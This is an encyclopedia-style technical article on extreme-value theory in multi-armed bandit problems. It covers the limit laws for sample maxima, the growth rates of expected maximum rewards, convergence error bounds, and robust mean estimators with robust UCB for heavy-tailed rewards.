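# Extreme-Value Reward Tails in Bandit Problems

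## Bandit problems and the laws of the largest sample

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several sources of random reward and sees only the reward from the source it chose. Extreme-value theory is the branch of probability that describes the largest of many random samples, such as the highest flood in a century of river records. It is relevant to bandit problems when rare, very large rewards determine which source is worth choosing or how long the learner takes to find out.

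### The bandit model

The name "bandit problem" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines must choose which one to play next, so each source of reward is called an "arm" and each choice a "pull". William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where each patient receives one of several treatments and the doctors learn only how that treatment worked. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes newer uses, such as choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor or which path a data packet should take through a network.

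The standard bandit problem, which Herbert Robbins formulated in 1952, has K arms. Each arm i has a fixed reward distribution, unknown to the learner, with mean μ_i. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. The learner does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The number of rounds n is called the horizon.

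According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the goals of collecting information and earning reward compete because the learner's own choices determine what it observes. Suppose two arms pay either 1 or 0, the better one paying 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm starts with a 0 and the worse arm with a 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the learner never tries the better arm again and loses an average of 0.1 per round for the rest of the game. Some deliberate exploration is therefore necessary, though each exploratory pull may reduce the learner's reward.

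### Total, recommendation, single best reward

Most work on bandits takes the total reward as the goal. Write μ* for the highest mean among the arms, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap of arm i, X_t for the reward in round t, and T_i(n) for the number of times the learner pulls arm i in n rounds. The mean regret is

R_n = n μ* − E[X_1 + … + X_n] = Δ_1 E[T_1(n)] + … + Δ_K E[T_K(n)].

Proofs mostly use the right-hand form. Each pull of arm i adds Δ_i to the regret on average, so the regret can be bounded by bounding the number of pulls of inferior arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity the pseudo-regret because it compares the learner with the arm that is best on average, rather than the arm with the highest total reward over the n rounds. Random fluctuations generally rule out any guarantee better than order √n against the latter arm, while the pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log n.

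The usual way to achieve logarithmic regret is optimism under uncertainty. The learner assumes each arm is as good as the data so far allow and pulls the one that looks best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents the simplest rule of this kind, UCB1, which adds to each arm's average reward a margin that shrinks as the arm is pulled more often. The sum is an upper confidence bound (UCB). For rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable margin in round t is √(c ln t / (2T)), where T is the number of pulls of the arm so far and c is a constant above 2. An arm with a high bound either gives high rewards or has had few pulls, and both are reasons to choose it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the mean regret is then at most the sum of (2c/Δ_i) ln n over the inferior arms, plus a constant. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any rule that performs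 reasonably on every problem. The margin has to reflect how closely an average of rewards clusters around its mean, which is easy to control for bounded rewards but not for rewards with power-law tails.

Sometimes the rewards earned along the way are irrelevant. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, in which every badly treated patient counts, with a test of several formulas for a cosmetic cream, in which only the formula that goes on sale matters. In the cosmetic case the learner uses its n pulls purely to explore and then recommends an arm J. The simple regret is

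r_n = μ* − μ_J,

the gap of the recommended arm.

A learner that recommends each arm with probability T_i(n)/n has an expected simple regret of exactly R_n/n, so low mean regret leads to good recommendations up to a point. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that low mean regret also limits how fast simple regret can shrink. Suppose a learner keeps its mean regret below a constant times ε(n) on every problem with 0-or-1 rewards. Then for any three or more such arms with distinct means below 1, there is an ordering of the arms under which the expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2) exp(−D ε(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. With ε(n) = ln n, this lower bound is a negative power of n, whereas pulling all arms equally often makes the simple regret shrink exponentially fast. The learner with low mean regret seldom pulls arms that look inferior, so if early bad luck makes the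 best arm look inferior, the learner gathers little evidence to correct the mistake. Equal pulling has the advantage only at long horizons, and Bubeck and colleagues find that for small and moderate n, some rules designed for low mean regret recommend better arms.

A learner may also care only about getting one very large reward. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026), which dates from 2014, gives the example of network security, where the compromised machine may be the one that opens the most connections at once. The learner's score is the largest reward it sees in n pulls, and the extreme regret is how far that score falls short of the best single arm's. An arm that occasionally gives enormous rewards often has a small mean, so a rule designed to maximize total reward can settle on the wrong arm.

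An arm with a lower mean reward can be more likely to produce the largest single reward. For example, arm A might give rewards spread evenly between 1 and 3, with mean 2, while arm B gives rewards of at least 1 that exceed any x ≥ 1 with probability x^(-3), with mean 1.5. Over 1,000 pulls, A yields about 2,000 in total and B about 1,500. But A's rewards never exceed 3, while the chance that at least one of B's 1,000 rewards exceeds 10 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

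### The three limit laws

The step behind that 63% works for any distribution. Let F(x) = P(X ≤ x) be the distribution function of a reward, and M_n the largest of n independent samples. The maximum is at most x exactly when every sample is, so

P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

At a fixed level x with F(x) < 1, the probability F(x)^n that the largest of n independent samples is at most x goes to zero as n grows, because the maximum moves towards the top of the range. To get an informative limit, we must rescale the maximum, much as the central limit theorem rescales sums, with a shift b_n and a scale a_n > 0 chosen so that F(a_n x + b_n)^n approaches a distribution function G(x). Since (1 − q)^n is close to exp(−nq) for small q, the condition for a limit is that n(1 − F(a_n x + b_n)), the expected number of samples above the moving level, converges to some τ(x) as n grows. Then G(x) = exp(−τ(x)). The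 limit therefore depends only on the tail function 1 − F at high levels, not on the bulk of the distribution.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found the possible limits in 1928, though *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) describes their proofs as mere sketches. Boris Gnedenko gave a full treatment in 1943. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, any limit that is not concentrated on a single point belongs to one of three families, up to shifting and rescaling. The formulas below follow Lo (2018), *Weak Convergence (IIA)*.

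| Limit law | G(x) | Tails that lead to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, α > 0 | exp(-x^(-α)) for x > 0, and 0 below | power-law tails with exponent α | Pareto, Cauchy |
| Weibull, β > 0 | exp(-(-x)^β) for x < 0, and 1 above | finite upper limit, approached at a power rate with exponent β | uniform (β = 1) |
| Gumbel | exp(-e^(-x)) for all x | tails that vanish faster than any power, with some regularity | exponential, normal |

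With a location m and a scale s written out, the Fréchet distribution function is exp(-((x-m)/s)^(-α)) for x > m.

Lo checks one simple case of each. For the Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = x^(-α) for x ≥ 1, no shift is necessary and the right stretch is n^(1/α):

P(M_n ≤ n^(1/α) x) = (1 − x^(-α)/n)^n → exp(-x^(-α)).

For the exponential distribution with rate 1, subtracting ln n from the maximum M_n is enough. The probability that M_n − ln n ≤ x is (1 − e^(-x)/n)^n for large enough n, which tends to exp(−e^(-x)), the Gumbel law. For the uniform distribution on (0, 1), the rescaled maximum n(M_n − 1) has distribution function (1 + x/n)^n for negative x and large enough n, which tends to e^x, the Weibull law with β = 1.

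Only three families are possible because the limit must satisfy a consistency requirement. The largest of nk samples is also the largest of k block maxima, each taken over n samples. If maxima approach the shape G, then the largest of k independent draws from G must also have the shape G after a shift and a stretch, so that G(a_k x + b_k)^k = G(x). Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, call such laws max-stable, and the three families are the only ones up to shift and stretch. The Fréchet case is easy to verify, since raising exp(-x^(-α)) to the power k gives exp(-k x^(-α)), which is the same law stretched by the factor k^(1/α).

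Statisticians often merge the families into one formula, exp(-(1 + γx)^(-1/γ)), in which γ = 1/α gives the Fréchet law, γ = −1/β the Weibull law and the limit γ → 0 the Gumbel law. The term "tail index" can refer to either γ or α. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) uses it for γ, so a large index means a heavy tail, whereas a heavy tail has a small index when the term refers to α.

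The name "Weibull" is even more confusing, because it refers to both a limit law and a different distribution used in reliability engineering. The reliability distribution describes lifetimes and strengths. It is positive and has no upper limit, with P(X > x) = exp(-x^k) in its simplest form. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that its maxima follow the Gumbel law and that the clash of names is historical. The two distributions are mirror images, since if X has the reliability distribution with exponent k, then −X has the limit law in the table with β = k. Engineers study the weakest of many parts, and changing the sign turns a minimum into a maximum. In bandit problems with bounded rewards, "Weibull" always means the limit law.

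### Regular variation and the domains of attraction

Gnedenko made "power-law tail" precise through regular variation. A tail function is regularly varying with index −α if, for every λ > 0,

(1 − F(λx)) / (1 − F(x)) → λ^(-α) as x → ∞.

Far out in the tail, multiplying the level by a fixed factor divides the probability of exceeding it by a corresponding fixed factor, whatever the starting level. With α = 2, doubling the level divides the probability by four. Bingham and Ostaszewski state that rescaled maxima follow the Fréchet law with exponent α if and only if the tail is regularly varying with index −α.

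Every such tail has the form x^(-α) L(x), where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(λx)/L(x) → 1. Constants and ln x are both slowly varying. Most bandit papers assume slightly more, that L approaches a constant C, so that P(X > x) ≈ C x^(-α). This excludes tails such as x^(-2) ln x, but Carpentier and Valko regard the extra restriction as almost minimal.

When the distribution has a density f, Richard von Mises's 1936 condition is often quicker to check. If x f(x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to a positive number α as x grows, the suitably rescaled maximum converges in distribution to the Fréchet law with exponent α. The ratio is the steepness of the tail on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the condition means that the slope approaches −α. The ratio is constant at α for a Pareto distribution. For the standard exponential distribution it equals x, which grows without bound, so no power law fits its tail.

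The Weibull law requires the same kind of condition, but near a finite upper limit x* on the rewards. The probability that a reward falls within ε of x* must vary regularly, so that P(X > x* − λε) / P(X > x* − ε) → λ^β as ε → 0. A uniform distribution has β = 1, while a density that falls linearly to zero at x* has β = 2 and produces fewer samples near the limit.

Laurens de Haan gave the Gumbel condition in 1970–71. Let a(t) be the average amount by which samples above t exceed it. The condition is that (1 − F(t + x a(t))) / (1 − F(t)) tends to e^(-x) as t moves to the top of the range. This means that the excess over a high level, divided by its average, is approximately exponential. *How fast extinction occurs in bisexual populations with size-depending mating dynamics?* (2025) points out that the Gumbel class contains both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, where "heavy" means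 heavier than every exponential tail. The lognormal distribution is heavy in that sense, but it belongs to the Gumbel class rather than the Fréchet class because its tail falls faster than any power. Some bounded rewards also belong to the Gumbel class rather than the Weibull class: a tail proportional to exp(-1/(1-x)) just below an upper limit of 1 vanishes too quickly for any exponent β.

### Maxima without a limit law

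The theorem restricts the possible limits but doesn't guarantee that one exists. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) gives the best-known exception, the distribution with P(X > x) = 1/ln x for x > e. About 7% of its samples exceed a million, and about 3.6% exceed a trillion. Its tail is slowly varying (α = 0), so it is heavier than every power law. Since P(ln X > y) = 1/y for y > 1, the logarithm of a sample is a Pareto variable with α = 1, and (ln M_n)/n has a Fréchet limit. The logarithm of the maximum therefore fluctuates by amounts of order n, so the maximum fluctuates by factors that grow exponentially with n, and no single stretch a_n can compensate for them.

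Discrete rewards can fail for a milder reason. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) notes that the maxima of binomial, geometric and Poisson variables have no proper limit law. A binomial variable with one trial is the 0-or-1 reward of the standard bandit model, whose maximum is 1 as soon as any pull succeeds, leaving no variation to rescale. For a geometric reward, suppose the probability of exceeding k halves each time k increases by 1. The maximum of n rewards then lies within a few integers of log₂ n, and how its probability is divided among those integers depends on the fractional part of log₂ n, which never settles as n grows. *An elementary approach to extreme values theory* (2008) proves that no sequence of increasing transformations, linear or not, fixes this.

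Even where a limit exists, it can be a poor approximation at a realistic horizon. Fisher and Tippett noticed that maxima of normal samples approach the Gumbel law extremely slowly. According to *Tauberian Korevaar*, the convergence is so slow that a different approximation is better for numerical work.

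## How fast the largest reward grows under each kind of tail

The constants that rescale a maximum in the limit theorems also give its growth rate, and we can find them by counting how many rewards to expect above a given level. Among n independent rewards, the expected number above x is n P(X > x). This equals 1 at the level u_n where P(X > u_n) = 1/n, so the largest reward should lie near u_n. All n rewards fall below u_n with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for large n, so the maximum exceeds u_n about 63% of the time.

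Under a power-law tail, P(X > x) ≈ C x^(-α), setting the tail probability to 1/n gives u_n = (Cn)^(1/α), which grows as a power of n. An exponential tail, P(X > x) ≈ a e^(-λx), gives u_n = (ln n + ln a)/λ, which grows far more slowly. If rewards have an upper limit x* and P(X > x* − ε) ≈ A ε^β, then u_n lies (An)^(-1/β) below the limit. *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, a 2015 paper on the search for the largest bounded reward, assumes only that the probability of a reward within ε of the limit is at least A ε^β for small ε. The paper notes that this holds with β = 1 whenever the density of the rewards stays above the constant A.

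### From a typical level to an expected maximum

The expected maximum also depends on how M_n, the largest of the n rewards, scatters around u_n. Suppose the reward distribution is continuous. Replace each reward by the probability that a fresh reward would exceed it. The results are n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and the largest reward corresponds to the smallest of them. The smallest of n uniform numbers exceeds t/n with probability (1 − t/n)^n, which approaches e^(-t). So if we evaluate the tail function at M_n and multiply by n, we get approximately a random variable Z with the exponential distribution of mean 1. Solving for the maximum gives

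- power-law tail: M_n ≈ (Cn)^(1/α) Z^(-1/α)
- exponential tail: M_n ≈ (ln n + ln a − ln Z)/λ
- bounded tail: x* − M_n ≈ (An)^(-1/β) Z^(1/β)

The mean of Z^s is the integral of t^s e^(-t) over positive t. This is Γ(1 + s), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorials to non-integers. The mean of −ln Z is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Therefore

- power-law tail with α > 1: E[M_n] ≈ (Cn)^(1/α) Γ(1 − 1/α)
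- exponential tail: E[M_n] ≈ (ln n + ln a + 0.577)/λ
- bounded tail: x* − E[M_n] ≈ (An)^(-1/β) Γ(1 + 1/β)

For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, A = β = 1, so the last formula gives an expected shortfall of 1/n, while the exact value is 1/(n + 1). The limit laws are max-stable, so the growth is exact at every n when the rewards themselves follow one of them. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) shows that the mean of the largest of n Fréchet rewards is n^(1/α) times the mean of a single reward, and that for Gumbel rewards it exceeds the mean of a single reward by ln n.

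Convergence to a limit law does not guarantee that expected values converge, because a tiny chance of an enormous reward can raise an average considerably. A theorem in *On convergence of entropy of distribution functions in the max domain* (2014) shows that they do converge for all three families, provided that any negative rewards have a finite mean. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, prove the exponential formula separately, including its constant. They also note that exponentiating rewards with an exponential tail produces rewards with a power-law tail, and the rate λ becomes the exponent α. This is why the exponential formula contains ln n and the power-law formula contains a power of n.

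The spread of the maximum also depends on the tail. Under an exponential tail, its standard deviation levels off at about 1.28/λ while the maximum keeps growing, so the ratio of M_n to (ln n)/λ approaches 1. Pickands (1968), in *Moment Convergence of Sample Extremes*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of stability to hold on average. Maxima of power-law samples lack this stability, because their standard deviation grows as fast as their mean when α is above 2 and is infinite when α is 2 or less.

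### Tails with no finite expected maximum

The power-law formula requires α > 1 because otherwise the largest reward has an infinite mean. The mean of a positive reward is the integral of P(X > x) over x ≥ 0. With the tail C x^(-α), the interval from x to 2x contributes an amount proportional to x^(1-α). If α > 1, this contribution shrinks by a constant factor each time x doubles, so the integral is finite. If α = 1, each doubling contributes the same amount, C ln 2, and if α < 1, each contributes more than the last. In both cases the mean of a single reward is infinite. The largest of n rewards is at least as large as the first, so its mean is infinite too.

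The maximum in any run is still finite, and its typical size still follows the 1/n rule. Its median is about (Cn/ln 2)^(1/α), which is about 2.1 million for α = 1/2, C = 1 and n = 1,000. But the extreme regret compares expected maxima, so it can't be used to distinguish between two arms whose expected maxima are both infinite. Carpentier and Valko therefore assume that every arm has α > 1, as do Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) in *Max K-armed bandit*.

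When α is just above 1, the expected maximum is finite but well above the maximum in a typical run. It is 2.1 times the median when α = 1.5 and 7.5 times when α = 1.1, because rare runs with an extremely large reward raise the average.

### The value of extra pulls

Suppose the learner has pulled an arm n times and can pull it m more times. Replacing n by n + m in the formulas gives the expected gain. When m is much smaller than n, the first term of a Taylor expansion is enough. S_n is the expected shortfall x* − E[M_n].

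| Tail | Gain from m extra pulls | Order in n | Effect of halving n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α > 1 | E[M_n] m/(αn) | m n^(-(1-1/α)) | multiplies E[M_n] by 2^(-1/α) |
| Exponential | m/(λn) | m n^(-1) | subtracts (ln 2)/λ from E[M_n] |
| Bounded | S_n m/(βn) | m n^(-(1+1/β)) | multiplies S_n by 2^(1/β) |

The value of one more pull falls in all three cases, even though the expected maximum grows without limit in the first two. It falls most slowly when α is close to 1. When an arm's rewards are bounded, further pulls soon add almost nothing, particularly when β is small and many rewards lie near the upper bound.

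The same expansion gives the reduction in an arm's expected maximum when some pulls go to other arms, and Achab and colleagues use it that way in a lower bound on regret. Take an arm with α = 1.5 and C = 1. At a horizon of 100,000, a learner that uses 5,000 pulls elsewhere reduces the expected maximum from this arm by about 190. At a horizon of 100 million, the same 5,000 pulls lower it by only about 19, although the expected maximum is 100 times as large. A fixed amount of exploration, or an amount that grows slowly with n, therefore has little effect at long horizons. But if the learner always uses 5% of its pulls elsewhere, the reduction stays at 3.4% of the expected maximum, or about 19,000 at the longer horizon.

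Inverting the formulas gives the number of pulls needed for a given improvement. Under a power-law tail, doubling the expected maximum takes 2^α times as many pulls, a factor of about 2.8 for α = 1.5 and 32,768 for α = 15. Under an exponential tail, doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of pulls. When rewards have an upper limit, halving the gap between the largest reward and that limit takes 2^β times as many pulls.

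### Three Pareto arms and three with lighter tails

Achab and colleagues test their algorithms on three arms with exact Pareto distributions, over a horizon of 100,000 pulls. Each arm has the tail C x^(-α) above its smallest possible reward, C^(1/α), and the mean α C^(1/α)/(α − 1). The table below adds three arms for comparison: one with exponential rewards of rate 1, one with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 10, and one whose density falls linearly to zero at 10, so that β = 2.

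| Arm | Mean | Expected maximum, n = 100,000 | Expected maximum, n = 50,000 | Gain from 1,000 more pulls at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Pareto, α = 15, C = 10^8 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.005 |
| 2: Pareto, α = 1.5, C = 1 | 3.0 | about 5,800 | about 3,600 | 38 |
| 3: Pareto, α = 10, C = 10^5 | 3.5 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.010 |
| Uniform, β = 1, limit 10 | 5.0 | 9.9999 | 9.9998 | 0.000001 |
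| Linear density, β = 2, limit 10 | 3.3 | 9.972 | 9.960 | 0.00014 |

The ranking of the three Pareto arms by expected maximum is the reverse of their ranking by mean. Arm 1 has the highest mean because its rewards are never below 3.4, but they are seldom much higher. Its chance of giving a reward above 10 is one in ten million, compared with one in 100,000 for arm 3 and about 3% for arm 2.

In this example, the reversal appears even over a short horizon. With two pulls, arm 2 has the highest expected maximum, at 4.5 against 3.8 for arm 1 and 3.7 for arm 3. Arm 3 passes arm 1 at five pulls. Arm 2's expected maximum of 5,800 after 100,000 pulls is an average over very unequal runs. In half of them, the largest reward is below about 2,750.

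The exponential arm, which has a lighter tail than the power-law arms, has the lowest mean of the six arms but the second-highest expected maximum. In theory any power-law arm must eventually overtake it, but arm 3 needs about 7 million pulls to do so. The uniform arm, also lighter-tailed, has the highest mean, and its expected maximum at 100,000 pulls exceeds that of arm 1. Arm 1 needs about 5.3 million pulls before its expected maximum reaches 10.

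Achab and colleagues prove that among power-law arms with α > 1, the one with the smallest α has the highest expected maximum once n is large enough. The n required depends on the constants C as well as the exponents. For example, an arm with α = 2 and C = 1 has a heavier tail than an arm with α = 3 and C = 1,000, but its expected maximum is smaller until about 200,000 pulls and doesn't reach twice the other's until about 12.7 million. With fewer than about 200,000 pulls, a learner that chose the arm with the smallest exponent would choose the wrong one, even if it identified that exponent perfectly.

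### Why regular variation gives no rate

The approximations above hold in the limit of large n, so a finite-horizon guarantee also requires a bound on their error. For sums of rewards with a finite third moment, the Berry–Esseen theorem gives a general bound of order 1/√n on the error in the central limit theorem. According to Bartholmé and Swan (2013), in *Rates of convergence towards the Fréchet distribution*, no such general theorem exists for the Fréchet limit, because the rate of convergence varies too much between distributions.

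Regular variation describes the tail only in the limit and does not bound how slowly the tail approaches it. Mansanarez, Poly and Swan (2025), in *Stein's method for Fréchet approximation*, give examples of how this affects the largest gap between the distribution function of the rescaled maximum and that of its Fréchet limit. For exact Pareto rewards, the gap is about 0.27/n. For the tail x^(-α)/(1 + ln x), it shrinks at the rate (ln ln n)/ln n. For x^(-α)/ln ln x, the rate is 1/ln ln n, which falls only from 0.38 to 0.30 as n goes from a million to a trillion.

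These slow examples have no constant C, because the factor multiplying x^(-α) tends to zero. Convergence can still be slow when C exists. For example, a tail that equals x^(-2) (1 + 1/ln x) for large x has α = 2 and C = 1. Near the level √n, where the maximum lies, the pure power law is off by a fraction of about 2/ln n, which is 14% for a million samples and 7% for a trillion. By replacing 1/ln x with a term that vanishes more slowly, we can make convergence as slow as we like.

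Carpentier and Valko therefore adopt a slightly stronger assumption, the second-order Pareto condition, also known as the Hall condition. It requires positive constants α, C, C′ and ρ such that, for all x > 0,

|P(X > x) − C x^(-α)| ≤ C′ x^(-α(1+ρ)).

The exponent ρ controls how fast the tail approaches an exact power law. Relative to C x^(-α), the error at level x is at most (C′/C) x^(-αρ). At the level (Cn)^(1/α), where the maximum lies, this bound is of order n^(-ρ). A second error, of order 1/n, comes from replacing (1 − q)^n by exp(−nq), and it remains even for exact Pareto rewards. Mansanarez and colleagues argue heuristically that for smooth tails, the total error in the distribution of the maximum is of the same order as the sum of these two errors. The first dominates when ρ < 1 and the second when ρ > 1.

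The Cauchy distribution has ρ = 2, so its maxima converge at the rate 1/n. The Burr distribution, with P(X > x) = (1 + x^k)^(-τ), has tail exponent α = kτ and ρ = 1/τ. Mansanarez and colleagues calculate that when τ > 1, their measure of the error shrinks as n^(-1/τ), in agreement with the general argument.

### Bounds on the error in the expected maximum

A learner that estimates expected maxima from α and C relies on (Cn)^(1/α) Γ(1 − 1/α) being accurate. Carpentier and Valko prove that under the second-order Pareto condition with α > 1, the error of this formula is at most

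4 D_2 (Cn)^(1/α)/n + 2C′ D_(1+ρ) (Cn)^(1/α)/(C^(1+ρ) n^ρ) + B,

where D_p = Γ(p − 1/α)/α. The first two terms correspond to the errors of relative size 1/n and n^(-ρ). The last term, B, is a cut-off level used in the proof. For large n it equals (2C′n)^(1/(α(1+ρ))), so it grows with n for every finite ρ. It grows more slowly than the expected maximum, so the relative error still vanishes, but the bound on the absolute error becomes worse as the learner takes more samples.

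Carpentier and Valko write the expected maximum as the integral of P(M_n > x) over positive x, and they write the Fréchet mean as the same kind of integral. The error is then at most the integral of the gap between P(M_n ≤ x) and exp(−nC x^(-α)). Above B, the second-order condition keeps the gap small, and integrating the gap gives the first two terms. Below B, they use only the fact that two probabilities differ by at most 1, so this range contributes at most B.

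Achab and colleagues improve this last step. The level B is far below the typical size of the maximum, so both probabilities are almost zero there. The maximum can be below B only if all n rewards are, and the second-order condition implies that

P(X ≤ B)^n ≤ (1 − C B^(-α)/2)^n ≤ exp(−nC B^(-α)/2).

Since B^α grows as n^(1/(1+ρ)), the exponent nC B^(-α)/2 grows as n^(ρ/(1+ρ)). The Fréchet probability below B is at least as small. The region therefore contributes at most 2B exp(−H n^(ρ/(1+ρ))) rather than B, for some positive constant H, and this contribution soon becomes negligible.

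The improvement is large. With α = 2 and ρ = C = C′ = 1, the expected maximum of a million samples is about 1,772. Carpentier and Valko's bound on the error is about 38, nearly all of it from B, while Achab and colleagues' is below 0.003. At 100 million samples, the older bound rises to about 119 and the newer one shrinks further.

The newer bound tends to zero whenever ρ > 1/α, which includes every ρ ≥ 1. When ρ < 1/α, its second term grows as n^(1/α-ρ), and the actual error can grow too. For example, the Burr tail (1 + √x)^(-4) has α = 2, C = 1 and ρ = 1/4. For 10,000 samples, the formula gives an expected maximum of 177, while the true value is about 154. For 100 million samples, it gives 17,725, while the true value is about 17,480. The absolute error therefore grows from 24 to 244, although the relative error falls from 15% to 1.4%.

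## Power-law rewards when the total counts

For a learner that wants a large total, rare large rewards are mainly a source of error, because the learner has to compare the arms' means and a single reward can distort an average. The size of the distortion depends on which moments of the reward distribution are finite. For a positive reward X, the mean of X^p is the integral of p x^(p-1) P(X > x) over positive x, so under the tail C x^(-α) it is finite only for p below α. If α is above 2, the variance is finite and the error of an average of n rewards shrinks as 1/√n. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance isn't, and the learner needs more samples to tell two means apart.

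### How one reward distorts an average

When α is between 1 and 2, the largest of n rewards is of order n^(1/α). If only values of a reward X below a level L are counted, the mean of X² grows as L^(2-α). The sum of the rewards below L = n^(1/α) then has a variance of order n × n^((2-α)/α) = n^(2/α). Its standard deviation is also of order n^(1/α), so the largest reward alone is about as big as the random error of the whole sum. Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which is of order n^(-(1-1/α)).

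To separate two means that are Δ apart, the learner must bring this error below Δ, which takes about Δ^(-α/(α-1)) samples instead of Δ^(-2). The exponent is -3 when α = 1.5 and -11 when α = 1.1. At α = 1.5, a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,000 samples rather than 100, up to constants, and halving the gap multiplies the number of samples by eight rather than four.

The errors are also lopsided. When rewards are positive and α = 1.5, the average of a long run falls below the true mean about two times in three, because most runs contain too few of the very large rewards. In other runs a single reward pushes the average far too high. For the Pareto arm with α = 1.5, C = 1 and mean 3, the chance that one reward has raised the average by more than 0.5 is 2.8% after 10,000 pulls and still 0.28% after a million.

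This slow decline is a serious problem for upper confidence bounds. The learner consults the bound in every round, so the probability that it fails in round t has to fall quickly, for example as t^(-2). Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study what the ordinary average can guarantee when the mean of |X − μ|^p is at most v for some p between 1 and 2. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of s rewards exceeds μ by no more than

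(3v / (δ s^(p-1)))^(1/p),

and that this is the right order of magnitude. If we set δ = t^(-2), the margin grows with t even for an arm that the learner has pulled in every round, so it is useless.

### Estimators that resist large rewards

Bubeck and colleagues solve this problem by replacing the ordinary average. Their simplest substitute is the truncated mean, which counts a reward as zero if its absolute value exceeds a threshold B. Suppose the mean of |X|^p is at most u. The rewards above B then contribute at most u/B^(p-1) to the mean, so cutting them off causes a bias of at most that size. The mean of the squared rewards that remain is at most u B^(2-p). Raising the threshold reduces the bias but increases the scatter. With n samples, the two balance at B = (un/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), where both errors are of order

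u^(1/p) (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1-1/p).

The power of n is the same as for the ordinary average, but the dependence on δ is now only logarithmic. Setting the failure probability δ to t^(-2) therefore introduces a factor of order ln t rather than a power of t.

The median of means also achieves this order. The learner divides the rewards into about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. An enormous reward distorts only its own block's average. Suppose the blocks are large enough that each average is too high with probability at most 1/4. The median is too high only if at least half the averages are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The error depends on how far rewards scatter around their mean, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it. The truncated mean lacks this property because it truncates around zero.

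A third estimator, by Olivier Catoni, passes the rewards through a function that grows only logarithmically. It has the best constants of the three, but its guarantee requires a known bound on the variance, and the learner must store every reward.

### Robust UCB

Robust UCB is the upper-confidence rule that Bubeck and colleagues build on these estimators. In round t, the learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

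(robust estimate of the mean) + u^(1/p) (c ln(t²)/s)^(1-1/p),

where s is the number of pulls of that arm so far and c is a constant that depends on the estimator. With the median of means, a bound on the mean of |X − μ|^p takes the place of u.

If the estimates stay within their margins, the learner pulls an inferior arm only while its margin is at least half its gap Δ_i. Solving for s gives a number of pulls of order u^(1/(p-1)) Δ_i^(-p/(p-1)) ln n. Each pull costs Δ_i, so the mean regret is at most of order

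Σ (u/Δ_i)^(1/(p-1)) ln n,

plus a constant multiple of the gaps. For p = 2, this is the familiar (ln n)/Δ_i. Finite variance is therefore enough for the same order of regret as with bounded rewards, and power-law tails with α above 2 cost only constant factors. For p = 1.5, the dependence on the gap worsens to (ln n)/Δ_i².

At a given horizon n, regret is largest for an intermediate gap Δ. If the gap is tiny, confusing the arms adds little regret, at most nΔ in total, and if it is large, the learner finds the best arm quickly. With K arms and u = 1, the worst gap is about (K/n)^(1-1/p), where nΔ equals K Δ^(-1/(p-1)). The worst-case regret is then of order K^(1-1/p) n^(1/p), apart from a logarithmic factor. It grows as √n for p = 2 and as n^(2/3) for p = 1.5.

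Bubeck and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order in n and Δ, using arms with only two possible rewards. For p = 1.5 and Δ = 0.1, one arm gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.008 and the other with probability 0.004, and both otherwise give 0. Their means are 0.2 and 0.1, and the mean of |X|^1.5 is at most 1 for both. A learner typically needs more than a hundred pulls to see one nonzero reward, and it must see several to tell the two frequencies apart. Any rule that keeps its regret below every power of n on all problems with this moment bound must eventually pull the inferior arm about 809 ln n times. For p = 2, the corresponding arms give a reward of 5 with probabilities 0.04 and 0.02, and the number of pulls falls to about 158 ln n.

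A power-law arm satisfies a moment bound for every p below α but not for p = α, and the bound grows without limit as p approaches α. For the Pareto arm with α = 1.5 and C = 1, the mean of X^p is 15 at p = 1.4 and 150 at p = 1.49. Robust UCB's guarantee therefore approaches the power Δ^(-α/(α-1)) without reaching it. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives a rule that achieves this power. The rule pulls an inferior arm on the order of Δ^(-α/(α-1)) ln n times if that arm's tail lies below a multiple of x^(-α) and the best arm satisfies a condition described below. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same power of Δ for a class of arms with power-law tails.

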